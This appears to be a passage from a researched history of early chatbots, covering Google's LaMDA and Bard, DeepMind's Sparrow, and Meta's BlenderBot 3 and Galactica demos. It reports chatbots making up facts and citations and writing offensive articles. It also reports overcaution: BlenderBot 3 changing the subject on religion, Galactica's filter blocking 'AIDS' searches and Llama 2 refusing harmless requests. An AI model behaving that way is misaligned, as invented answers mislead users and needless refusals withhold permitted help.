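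Other executives took the same position in public. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, told a conference in San Francisco that these technologies brought "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later worked at Google, said on a podcast in 2025 that Google had been divided over LaMDA. In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, he recalls that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business. The other half, including Suleyman, thought it was the future of search, and he was "desperate" to release it. ITPro says he was still at Google when ChatGPT came out, but it also says he had launched his next company,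 Inflection, several months earlier. His account must therefore describe a period before that launch.

The two versions differ mainly over search advertising. In the reports of the December meeting, neither Pichai nor Dean gives lost advertising as a reason for waiting, while Suleyman remembers colleagues raising it openly. Pichai had good reason to avoid the subject. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* reports that Brian Nowak, an analyst at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, was already warning that investors would keep fearing that language models could take market share from Google. If Pichai had told thousands of employees that a chatbot threatened the search business, investors would probably have heard about it too.

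Suleyman has a stake in this account, since he now runs AI at Microsoft, which competes with Google and invested in OpenAI, and in his telling he saw what was coming when his employer did not. "Half" is also only his impression. But other evidence supports his picture of a divided company. De Freitas and Shazeer left over the same disagreement, and staff voted the question about LaMDA to the top of the list in December.

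The comparisons with OpenAI's models and the early reviews of Bard suggest that LaMDA was weaker than ChatGPT, at least for getting work done. Google's executives and Suleyman say it was about as good, but both sides benefit from that claim. It lets Google present its delay as a choice, and it makes Suleyman's frustration look justified. Pichai's later statement that Google had been close to launching a chatbot also makes the defeat look like a matter of timing. That statement is hard to reconcile with Ghahramani's "no, not at this stage" only weeks before ChatGPT came out.

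### Sparrow

DeepMind gave its reasons for keeping Sparrow private before ChatGPT existed, so it can't have invented them afterwards to excuse being late. Glaese and colleagues warned in September 2022 that their rules were not ready for real-world use. DeepMind's blog post that month warned that chatbots like Sparrow could invent information, use discriminatory language or encourage unsafe behaviour, as quoted in The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* (2023). The company presented Sparrow as a way to learn how to train safer chatbots.

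In January 2023, TIME reported that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was considering releasing Sparrow to a limited group of users in a "private beta" that year. The magazine said DeepMind was taking its time to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," Hassabis said. This explanation is slightly odd, because the Sparrow in the September paper already showed users its evidence. DeepMind may have wanted to make the citations more reliable, since more than a fifth of Sparrow's answers with evidence had failed DeepMind's test.

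It is unclear whether ChatGPT prompted the plan for a beta. Perrigo (2025), who conducted the interview, later wrote in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that it took place in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. The passage about Sparrow mentions ChatGPT, so at least part of it must date from after the release. If Hassabis was already considering a beta in November, DeepMind had begun to relax its caution without any pressure from OpenAI.

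The plan was still in place in March 2023, when Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) predicted a wider release that year. The following month Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. Hassabis told TIME that the merger let the two laboratories move faster. The combined laboratory worked on Gemini, the family of models that later powered Bard, and Sparrow does not seem to have reached the public. Once Google wanted a single strong competitor to ChatGPT, it had little use for a second chatbot built on an older model. DeepMind had probably not judged Sparrow too dangerous to release.

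DeepMind was also late because Hassabis had underestimated language models. UX Magazine published an excerpt from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography, in which Hassabis describes two mistakes. He had believed a machine could not understand words without experiencing the world they describe, so reading all of Wikipedia would probably not teach it that a dropped glass smashes. He had also thought human behaviour was too varied for internet text to capture most of it. He now thinks people wrote enough about their experience for a model to learn from it, and that the human raters who help train chatbots pass on some of their understanding.

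In an interview with UX Magazine, Mallaby said that Hassabis considered language models a dead end until GPT-3 was released in 2020. DeepMind also spread its research across many promising approaches, which is why it missed ChatGPT, according to the podcast Unsupervised Learning. Hassabis's admission that he had dismissed language models is fairly credible because it reflects poorly on him. His early doubts help explain why DeepMind had no chatbot like Sparrow sooner, but not why the company kept Sparrow private after building it.

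Hassabis has since said that, if he'd had his way, DeepMind would have left the technology "in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, according to tianpan.co (2026), a blogger's summary of Mallaby's book. He had already warned against "moving fast and breaking things" in the interview of November 2022, before he had a defeat to explain. That counts against reading the later remark as an attempt to make a defeat sound like a principle, although his Nobel Prize for AlphaFold makes that reading more plausible.

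### Bard's mistake

Google's fears about false answers came true almost as soon as it announced Bard. In an advertisement that Google posted on social media, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004. Reuters noticed the mistake before Google's launch event in Paris on 8 February 2023. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, reducing the company's value by about $100 billion, according to tianpan.co.

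In December 2022, Pichai and Dean told staff that errors would do more harm to Google than to a startup. The public response to chatbot errors seems to support them strongly. OpenAI had admitted on launch day that ChatGPT made things up, and people used it anyway. Google's and Microsoft's previews in February 2023 both contained factual errors, but Google's errors became the famous ones.

The fall in the share price probably had other causes. Microsoft had shown its new Bing the day before, so investors were also learning that Google's most profitable business faced a serious competitor. Google was also visibly in a hurry. At a meeting in early March, employees questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, about the company's plans, according to Mollman (2023). If Google had released LaMDA as an experiment in 2021, with plenty of warnings and no rival to beat, a mistake about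 a telescope might have done it very little harm.

The mistake is also better evidence about Google's checking than about whether a chatbot was safe to release. Google chose this answer for an advertisement, and someone could have corrected it with a quick search. The mistake embarrassed the company and cost shareholders money, but it probably didn't hurt anyone who read it.

Bing's chatbot is better evidence that releasing a chatbot could be risky. Users reported disturbing conversations with it in its first weeks, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of chats. Google's worries about unpredictable replies were therefore reasonable. But Microsoft quickly reduced the problem with this simple restriction, which suggests Google could have managed a wider trial than one limited to conversations about dogs.

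### Harm or revenue?

A rival's launch does nothing to make a company's own chatbot safer, but it can change the company's other reasons for waiting:

| Reason for holding a chatbot back | What changes when a rival launches | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| It might harm people | The chatbot is no safer, though people can now get similar answers elsewhere | Keep waiting for better test results, or launch if waiting no longer protects anyone |
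| It might embarrass the company | People expect chatbots to make mistakes, and being late is embarrassing too | Launch soon, with warnings and limited access |
| It might reduce search revenue | Some searches will go to the rival anyway | Launch soon, and put AI into search |

Google moved quickly after ChatGPT's launch. It reassigned teams in December and aimed to demonstrate more than 20 new AI products and a search engine with a chatbot by its conference in May 2023. Sergey Brin, a co-founder who had stepped back from daily work in 2019, asked for access to LaMDA's code on 24 January, according to tianpan.co. Less than ten weeks after the launch, Google announced Bard and said it was also looking at building similar technology into some search results. It told the Journal that there was now a lot of excitement about chatbots and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

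LaMDA had failed to satisfy Google's executives for more than two years. It is unlikely to have become safe enough in ten weeks, so Google had probably lowered its standard. Concern about harm to users is therefore less likely to have been the main reason for the delay, and worries about reputation and revenue fit much better. It is harder to choose between those two, because either would explain a quick launch. Google's use of trusted testers and a waiting list suggests it still feared embarrassment, while its plans for search suggest it was defending its revenue.

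A company that cared only about harm could also have decided to launch because keeping its own chatbot private no longer protected anyone. DeepMind had already reasoned this way about its Chinchilla research, which explained how to get more capable models from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that the company's ethics board had discussed whether publishing the research would be wrong, since less careful developers could use it. One reason DeepMind went ahead, he said, was that "we weren't the only people to know". This argument might have justified releasing Bard in 2023, but it doesn't explain the hurry, since a Google thinking only of the public could have kept testing while people used ChatGPT.

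In March 2023, Axios asked Hassabis whether Google had held back to protect its search business. He replied that "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics", but denied that fear had held Google back and said the issue was "being responsible". Both could be true of DeepMind, which had no search engine to protect and had not released Sparrow three months after ChatGPT, but they are harder to reconcile for Google, where competition seems to have changed what executives considered responsible. But a month later Hassabis told Mallaby, as quoted in *Book review*, "This is wartime," and accused OpenAI and Microsoft of parking their tanks on the lawn.

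Google's later behaviour suggests that the new standard was permanent. Reid, who had compared language models to a child making up answers, went on to lead Google Search. After some AI-written answers in search contained mistakes, she told staff that the company would not hold such features back because of "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. She said Google would test carefully, but would also take risks and fix problems as they came up.

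## What happened when the public used BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3 is the only general chatbot of the four that a large company opened to the public and kept open, so caution about releasing it cannot by itself explain its quiet reception. Meta later published hundreds of thousands of visitors' conversations with BlenderBot 3, in which the chatbot was seldom offensive but often lost track of the conversation.

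### The terms

Visitors had to be adults in the United States. According to Shuster and colleagues, they also had to accept that the demo was only for research and entertainment and that it might make untrue or offensive statements, and promise not to provoke offensive ones. A banner warning of the model's faults stayed on screen throughout. A checkbox let people exclude a conversation from the data Meta planned to release. Meta also advertised the site.

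BlenderBot 3 was available only in the United States, so Meyer (2022), writing from Berlin in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, could not try it. He suggested that this limit had saved Meta trouble in countries such as Germany, where the law is much less tolerant of Holocaust denial. But he thought a chatbot that learned only from Americans might end up with American biases.

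### The first week

Meta launched the demo on a Friday, and by Monday news outlets were reporting its false and antisemitic statements. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) described screenshots posted by Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, in which BlenderBot 3 said that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Business Insider had also found it repeating Jewish stereotypes. Headlines included the Algemeiner's *Meta’s Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Spews ‘Unacceptable’ Antisemitic Conspiracy Theory* (2022).

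Reporters also asked the chatbot about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meyer noted that it called him "a good businessman" in one conversation and "too creepy and manipulative" in another. Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* reported that the chatbot told BuzzFeed it was funny that he had so much money and still wore the same clothes. Its answers probably varied with the wording of the question and its search results.

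BlenderBot 3 also said that it was a Christian and a plumber. This is understandable, because Meta had trained it partly on dialogue from people playing invented characters, and Xu and colleagues confirm that they meant it to play a human character.

Several reports mentioned Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot. Unlike Tay, BlenderBot 3 did not learn from its users as they talked to it, so people could provoke it without changing how it responded to the next visitor.

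Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied on 8 August. She called the offensive responses "painful to see" but defended public demos as necessary for building better chatbots. The site had already collected 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of participants had given feedback. Of 260,000 chatbot messages, they had flagged 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic.

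By that count, visitors had flagged about 290 messages as inappropriate, or one in every 900. That rate is low, but a reporter could write a critical story from a single message. Meta could have cut the number of flagged messages tenfold, to about 29, and still had bad press that weekend.

### Nearly a quarter of a million conversations

Xu and colleagues later studied the demo in much more detail, using 227,637 conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022. These contained about 2.5 million messages from people and 2.8 million from the chatbot. Conversations averaged 23 messages.

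Meta's researchers wanted to separate ordinary conversations from those in which people were trying to trick or abuse the chatbot. There were too many to read, so they used the safety classifier that was already checking messages on the site. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. By this rule, 60,128 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial.

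Xu and colleagues admit that the 5% cutoff is fairly arbitrary. A single flagged message makes a conversation of 18 messages adversarial (5.6%) but leaves a conversation of 24 standard (4.2%). Lowering the cutoff to 2% raises the adversarial share from 26% to 42%, and lowering it to 1% raises the share to 47%. The classifier could also flag a sincere question about a sensitive subject. The 26% is therefore a rough measure of how often conversations triggered the safety system, and a poor measure of how many visitors were malicious.

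To assess quality, Meta had three crowdworkers judge each of about 13,000 messages and took the majority view. The messages came from both the visitors and the chatbot.

| Share of messages judged | Chatbot, all conversations | Chatbot, standard | Chatbot, adversarial | Visitors, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 83.1% | 85.5% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 10.3% |
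| Nonsensical | 6.0% | 5.3% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| Ignored the previous message | 6.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| Off topic | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Repetitive | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Visitors were more than nine times as likely as the chatbot to write something inappropriate. They had promised not to provoke the chatbot, but some evidently did anyway. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers judged nearly a quarter of the visitors' messages inappropriate.

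Pineau's figures had made the chatbot look safer than it was, though probably not on purpose. Over the whole period, visitors flagged about 0.1% of its messages as inappropriate, much as they had in the first few days, while crowdworkers judged 1.1% inappropriate. Most visitors never pressed a feedback button, so their flags missed most of the problems. Crowdworkers also disagreed with many of the flags, judging 46% of the messages flagged as inappropriate to be good.

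The chatbot wrote about 12 messages in an average conversation, so 1.1% comes to one inappropriate message in every seven or eight conversations. Bad messages of any kind came to about two per conversation on average. Someone who chatted for ten minutes would probably not have seen anything offensive, but would very likely have seen the chatbot ignore a question or say something that made no sense.

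### Comparing this with ChatGPT's first days

BlenderBot 3 took 15 weeks to reach 227,637 conversations, while ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days. These figures are not directly comparable, because one person can have many conversations and Xu and colleagues do not say how many people took part.

The BlenderBot 3 figure is also a minimum, because it leaves out everyone who chose not to share a conversation. Some of the difference in scale arose because only people in the United States could use BlenderBot 3, whereas ChatGPT was available in many countries from the start.

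Refusals to share probably don't explain most of the gap with ChatGPT, though. Even if every shared conversation came from a different person, more than three-quarters of users would have had to refuse to share for BlenderBot 3 to have reached a million users in those 15 weeks, and ChatGPT passed that number in five days.

BlenderBot 3's use also seems to have fallen quickly. The 70,000 conversations Pineau reported in about four days average nearly 18,000 a day. If all those visitors had agreed to share their conversations, the study's remaining conversations would average only about 1,600 a day. Some presumably refused, which would make the real drop smaller, but it was probably still steep.

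Later visitors may also have lost interest sooner. Xu and colleagues report that the full collection Meta released in 2023 contains over 353,000 conversations and about 6.2 million messages. Subtracting those in the study leaves about 125,000 later conversations with about a million messages, or roughly 8 messages per conversation, compared with 23 in the study. Meta may have counted or filtered the two sets differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

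### Was it too safe?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a forum in January 2023 that BlenderBot 3 was boring, and that "the reason it was boring was because it was made safe", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). This was the opposite of the problem in the headlines. He blamed Meta for being too careful about content, for example by having the chatbot change the subject when somebody asked about religion. ChatGPT, by contrast, would discuss the Quran or write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress.

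This is a different kind of caution from keeping a chatbot private, and it could explain why a public chatbot failed to interest the public. Some of Meta's data support LeCun. With the 1% cutoff, 47% of conversations counted as adversarial, so at least that many contained a flagged message. Since the chatbot changed the subject when its safety system flagged something, close to half of all conversations probably included at least one such change. Meta had warned in its launch post that avoiding sensitive topics could make responses seem off topic or less engaging.

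But even in the 53% of conversations where the safety system flagged almost no messages, crowdworkers judged 12.2% of the chatbot's messages bad, mostly because they made no sense or ignored what the visitor had just said. Loosening the rules on religion would not have fixed that. LeCun also had an obvious reason to prefer his explanation, since it was more flattering to Meta to say the chatbot was too safe than to say it wasn't good enough.

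### Was it useful?

Neither the conversation data nor Meta's published statistics show how many people came back. The nearest evidence comes from *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023), a Meta study of how people reacted to the chatbot and its website. Forty Americans each received $100 for a 90-minute session. They chatted freely for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, filled in a questionnaire and then talked to an interviewer.

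Participants rated how likely they were to want more conversations with BlenderBot 3 at about 3 out of 5 on average. They found it very friendly (a median of 5), fairly informative (4) and only moderately coherent (3). The median for offensiveness was 1, the lowest possible score. Forty paid participants in a quiet setting are a small and probably polite sample, and a single session can't show what anyone would do the following week.

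Half of the participants saw a version with a simple drawn face and half saw one without. The average desire for more chats was 3.4 with the face and 2.8 without it, a difference that could have been chance. The face clearly raised ratings of the chatbot's emotional awareness, from 2.5 to 3.5. Meta was studying how to make the chatbot better company. Some participants were confused about its purpose, partly because the word "chatbot" made them think of customer service. One suggested calling it "Buddy" or "Friend" to show that it was not there to do a job.

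Behrooz and colleagues thought a general problem with research chatbots was that they gave people no reason to talk to them beyond curiosity about a new AI. That seems right about BlenderBot 3, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT's page wasn't built around a particular task either. Curious visitors to ChatGPT could ask for an essay or some code and get something they could use. Meta had trained BlenderBot 3 mostly for conversation, and visitors used it that way, sending messages that averaged about ten words.

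Xu and colleagues report that the conversations covered a wide range of subjects, and that many after the launch were about divisive politics, Facebook, Meta and its chief executive, but they give no breakdown by topic. Few people need help with any of these subjects, but they are the kind of thing someone would ask about after reading that weekend's news.

### What the bad press did

Before the public launch, Meta ran a small trial with people recruited through advertisements. They had far fewer adversarial conversations than later visitors, set off the safety classifier less often, and talked much less about Meta or divisive politics. Xu and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the news stories and social media posts that followed the launch.

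People who click on an advertisement for a chatbot may be friendlier than those who hear about it from a journalist, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the press. But stories about a chatbot insulting its owner plausibly attracted people who wanted to see it happen again and were therefore harder to please.

Meta's reputation probably made the public reaction to BlenderBot 3 worse. A Google employee told Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post that people saw OpenAI as newer, with "fewer sins to pay for" than the big companies, and so gave ChatGPT less scrutiny. Most people in 2022 had never heard of OpenAI's chief executive, so few would have found it funny to get ChatGPT to insult him.

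Fortune (2023) thought the coverage had changed Meta's plans too. It concluded that it was no coincidence that Meta had said little about adding generative AI to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp after a "barrage of bad press" over BlenderBot 3 and then the trouble over Galactica. This is a reasonable guess about Meta's products. An unnamed source told Tiku that Meta's staff had to answer questions about how their work might look before launching or publishing it, and that public relations staff reviewed some projects. But the reaction to BlenderBot 3 did not stop Meta from releasing public demos, since it launched Galactica's three months later.

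The criticism did not shut BlenderBot 3 down. The chatbot's busiest known days were the first few, when the stories were coming out, and its use apparently fell afterward. Backlash probably doesn't explain its failure, because there is no sign of a growing audience that the criticism could have driven away. Most visitors seem to have come out of curiosity and found little reason to stay.

### BlenderBot 3x

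Meta had opened the demo to collect data for a better chatbot, and in that respect it worked. The improved version, BlenderBot 3x, used the same 175-billion-parameter base model as before. Xu and colleagues trained it in three rounds on the visitors' conversations, then had crowdworkers judge its replies in 213 harmless conversations from the demo:

| Model | Replies judged good |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% |
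| After one round | 88.7% |
| After two rounds | 90.9% |
| After three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters, with BlenderBot 3's original training | 75.8% |

For a conversation with 12 replies, this would cut the number of bad ones from nearly two to fewer than one.

The public's ratings were not enough to produce this improvement. In trials with a 3-billion-parameter version, Xu and colleagues found that training the chatbot to imitate visitors' messages made it worse, as might be expected given what some visitors had written. Training directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks did not improve it significantly. The big improvements came when a reward model labelled all the chatbot's messages good or bad, and the best reward models were also trained on about 23,000 judgements by paid crowdworkers. A reward model trained only on the public's marks matched the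 judgements of a panel of crowdworkers 80.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for one trained only on crowdworkers' labels. The public mainly supplied realistic conversations for the crowdworkers and the reward model to label.

LLaMA, the newer Meta base model that Stanford used for Alpaca, did worse than BlenderBot 3 after the same training, which makes it less clear that a weak base model held BlenderBot 3 back. Xu and colleagues suggest that LLaMA did worse because it was smaller and its pre-training data had not focused on dialogue, while BlenderBot 3's base model had been trained on a great many Reddit discussions. Apparently, a base model that was good for maths problems was not necessarily good for chat. However, the crowdworkers were judging replies to people who had come to chat, and LLaMA might have done better than BlenderBot 3 at drafting letters or explaining code.

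Xu and colleagues also compared BlenderBot 3x with the original in 957 conversations on the public website. Visitors gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its messages, against 2.12% for the original. They gave a thumbs-down to 1.40%, against 1.63% for the original, a small difference that could easily be chance. Visitors flagged fewer of its messages as off topic but slightly more as nonsensical or repetitive, so their ratings showed a less clear improvement than the crowdworkers' ratings did.

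Meta published these results in June 2023, ten months after the launch and about seven months after the last conversations in the study. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, while Meta was reporting an improvement to a chatbot that few people were using. Still, Meta released the conversations themselves, which was unusual and valuable because researchers outside OpenAI could not study ChatGPT's conversations.

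It is unclear when the demo closed, and Meta's project page gives no date. Popular Science described the demo as still available in early 2023, though more constrained than ChatGPT, and it stayed open long enough for the test of BlenderBot 3x.

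## Why Meta withdrew the Galactica demo after three days

Meta took Galactica's public demo offline on 17 November 2022, two days after launching it, while scientists and journalists complained that it wrote false science in a convincing style. The people involved have given different reasons, and the project's leader says the full story has not come out. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later with many of the same faults and kept it online, so those faults can't fully explain Meta's decision.

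### The launch

Galactica came from the team behind Papers with Code, a website that helps researchers find the code and test results for a paper. Ross Taylor and Robert Stojnic founded the site, and Meta bought it in 2019. On 15 November 2022 the team announced on Twitter that Galactica could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and write scientific code (post reproduced in Greene, 2022, *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*). Yann LeCun went further the same day, writing that a user could type in some text and get a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022).

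Taylor and colleagues had even used Galactica to help write their paper about it. It suggested missing citations and topics to discuss, and it helped with the abstract and conclusion.

Meta warned people about errors. On the website, it offered "no guarantees for truthful or reliable output" and cautioned that wrong text might look authentic and confident, according to Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense*. Every result came with a notice that language models are prone to hallucinate, according to press reports collected in World Culture Pictorial's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers*. But Meta was advertising the model for the kind of work in which these errors mattered most.

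### What people made it write

Some of the failures came from ordinary requests. In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) describe asking Galactica to explain technical concepts from their own fields. It used the right vocabulary but got details wrong, for example by confusing related algorithms. A CNET reporter found that it had trouble adding one and two and wrote lecture notes on bone biology that would have failed a college exam. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reports that other users got citations crediting real scientists with nonexistent papers, or links to nonexistent code.

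Other people tested Galactica with absurd or offensive requests. It wrote an encyclopedia article about the history of bears in space. When a blogger at AI Weirdness asked for the approved medical uses of Bigfoot's toenail clippings, it listed leg ulcers, nerve pain and psoriasis. Greene got it to write papers on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass, which it recommended as a source of "dietary silicon".

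Galactica fulfilled these requests because it was a base model. A real article titled "The benefits of X" nearly always lists some benefits, so a list of benefits is the most likely continuation whatever X is.

Meta had added a filter, but it also drew complaints. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice. This meant that a scientist studying HIV could not use the demo for her own subject. The filter also did not stop Greene from getting an article on the benefits of being white.

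### What the scientists objected to

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew well. He reported that its answers were always "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He worried more about other people's questions than his own, because most readers could not tell Galactica's text from real science, and he predicted "an era of deep scientific fakes".

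Snoswell and Burgess also argued that Galactica's explanations are no help to the people who need them if only an expert can tell whether they are right. They thought it might at best serve as a fancy autocomplete for people already competent in a subject. They pointed out that published papers lean towards positive and confident results, so a model trained on them is likely to produce text that sounds more certain than the evidence allows.

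Many critics were angrier about the advertising than about the model. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, complained that Meta had presented an autocomplete game as a place to get facts. AI Weirdness argued that Galactica had the same flaws as other large language models, and that the real problem was Meta's claim that it worked. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote in *A Few Words About Bullshit* that Galactica made things up like every other such model he had seen.

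The critics did not measure how often Galactica was wrong. People posted its worst answers, and some had worked hard to get them. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, called the model "a huge milestone", according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. But Meta couldn't use its benchmark results to answer the critics, because its main evaluations had not checked whether the model's long articles were true.

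### LeCun's defence and Ng's assessment

LeCun argued with critics for days. He pointed out that people had long predicted widespread misuse of language models and that it had mostly not happened. That was a fair point in November 2022, when developers had been able to use GPT-3 for more than two years. He also told Greene to read the paper's section on toxicity and bias. Galactica was less toxic than comparable models on standard tests, as The Algorithmic Bridge acknowledged, but those tests didn't measure how it would respond to a request for an article praising antisemitism.

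Some of LeCun's other arguments were weaker. He told Greene that academics and journalists are supposed to avoid being fooled, but Black was worried about everyone else. LeCun also objected that Galactica was not designed for the quick trials people were posting. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied that if its creators didn't want people to submit titles for encyclopedia articles, the home page should not have invited them to. LeCun's own launch post had promised a finished paper from a line of text, so users were testing roughly what he had advertised.

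Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, took a middle position in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. He found the research impressive and saw exciting uses for it, but he also saw a risk of large-scale fakery. He would have preferred Meta to assess the benefits and harms first, perhaps by giving a limited group access. He also asked people to be less vicious towards researchers who were doing their best, and praised the team for responding quickly.

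Ng also gave a technical reason for the errors. A false sentence can be as likely as a true one, so a model can predict text well and still produce false statements. He thought more factual models would require a different training objective or, more probably, a different design.

### Why the demo came down

Meta gave no reason in its first statement. The team thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", while leaving the models available to researchers. LeCun posted that it was no longer possible to "have some fun by casually misusing it", and shared a comment blaming critics such as Marcus for abusing the model. According to Gizmodo, he told CNET that the team took the demo down because it was "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter".

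Joelle Pineau gave a different reason a year later in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). She said Meta withdrew the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She thought people had expected a research project to be like a product, and that Meta had "probably misjudged" those expectations. She regretted releasing Galactica without a guide to responsible use.

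Pineau also described the launch as "low-key", which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's promise of complete papers. The project was closer to a product than Meta suggested. A spokesperson told CNET at the time that there were "no product plans", but Taylor has since said the team had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers together, to offer Galactica as a writing assistant.

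In a 2024 interview with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor said he was not sure he could talk about why the demo came down, but that people would be shocked if they knew the true reasons. He did not say what those reasons were. LeCun's and Pineau's explanations could both be partly true, and pressure from critics clearly played some part, but Taylor's remark is a good reason not to treat either explanation as complete.

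### An overstretched team

Taylor has been much more forthcoming about the launch. In a November 2023 statement that Willison (2023) quotes, he wrote that eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth as many as worked on other large language models. He said they were overworked and "lost situational awareness", and that they released a base model "without checks", trusting that four disclaimers would be enough for people to accept its faults. "Without checks" is a slight exaggeration, since there was a filter, but the team evidently hadn't prepared for the requests that Greene and others made.

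Language models were not a priority at Meta then, and Taylor thought OpenAI might have 200 people working on them. He told Lambert that his team wanted to be first, and that even a premature demo would quickly show what people wanted from such a model. The team planned to use visitors' requests for supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Journalists and other critics instead supplied requests that had little to do with science, which Taylor called a "free goal".

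Meta released the Galactica demo to collect users' questions so that it could later train the model to answer them. OpenAI also released ChatGPT to learn from its users, but it had already trained the model to answer their questions.

The team made the invented citations worse by raising the demo's temperature to 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model chooses something other than its most likely option, and higher values give more varied text. As a simplified example with made-up figures, suppose Galactica chooses a whole title at once from three papers, giving the right one a probability of 50% and two wrong ones 30% and 20%. With the temperature close to zero, it would always cite the right paper, but at 0.7 it would cite a wrong one about 43% of the time.

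Taylor told Lambert that the team chose the higher temperature because it improved the rest of the writing. He thinks this choice gave people the mistaken idea that a language model could not produce good citations. He has a point, but a lower temperature would not have solved the problem. In the team's own test, Galactica failed to name the right paper nearly two-thirds of the time.

More safety staff might have caught some of this. Dan Hendrycks, whose MATH benchmark the team had used to test Galactica, told CNET (*Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers*, 2022) that Meta's AI division had no safety team, unlike OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He wanted researchers to look for dangerous uses before a release. Snoswell and Burgess noted that Meta had also dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for potential harms from the company's products, earlier that year. Meta could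 have prevented the crushed-glass article without a research breakthrough if someone had tried that sort of request before the public did.

### Why ChatGPT survived

ChatGPT soon attracted similar complaints. Users found that it stated falsehoods fluently and made up references. Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written with the chatbot because too many were wrong. OpenAI left ChatGPT online, and a year later about 100 million people were using it every week, according to VentureBeat.

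An important difference was how the companies presented their products at launch. Both warned about false statements, but Meta offered Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, where a false statement defeats the purpose, while OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a general assistant. An assistant can be useful for tasks that don't depend on factual accuracy, such as writing a poem, or whose results the user can judge, such as making an email more polite. Galactica could be entertaining too, and Taylor fondly remembered a user who had it write a theorem about finding a girlfriend. But Lambert recalled that it would write a poem about a sad goldfish only if the user formatted the request as a heading, so most visitors were unlikely to discover such uses.

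Galactica also had a much more demanding audience than ChatGPT. Meta had invited scientists, who could check its answers against their own knowledge and had reason to fear fake papers, especially ones that cited them. Stack Overflow's ban suggests that ChatGPT fared little better with experts who judged it on accuracy, but they were a small part of its audience. Millions of other people used it for things that didn't need expert checking.

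The effect of the missing feedback training is harder to assess. Taylor doubts that RLHF would have saved Galactica, and told Lambert that even a better model would not have helped. He thinks people distrusted Meta too much, and that the revolution in language models had to start at a company with less baggage. He also points out that the team's attempt to block offensive material had itself offended people, so a more cautious model might only have attracted different complaints.

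If Galactica had been trained to refuse some requests and question false premises, it would probably have declined to write an article on the benefits of antisemitism and might have said that Bigfoot's toenails have no medical uses. The answers it gave instead made up much of the most damaging publicity. People complain about excessive caution too, but they tend to be less angry about it. Thomas Scialom, who worked on Galactica and Llama 2, said in Super Data Science's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023) that one of the two main complaints about Llama 2, a later Meta model, was that it was too safe. It might refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer program, for example, but Meta did not withdraw it over this.

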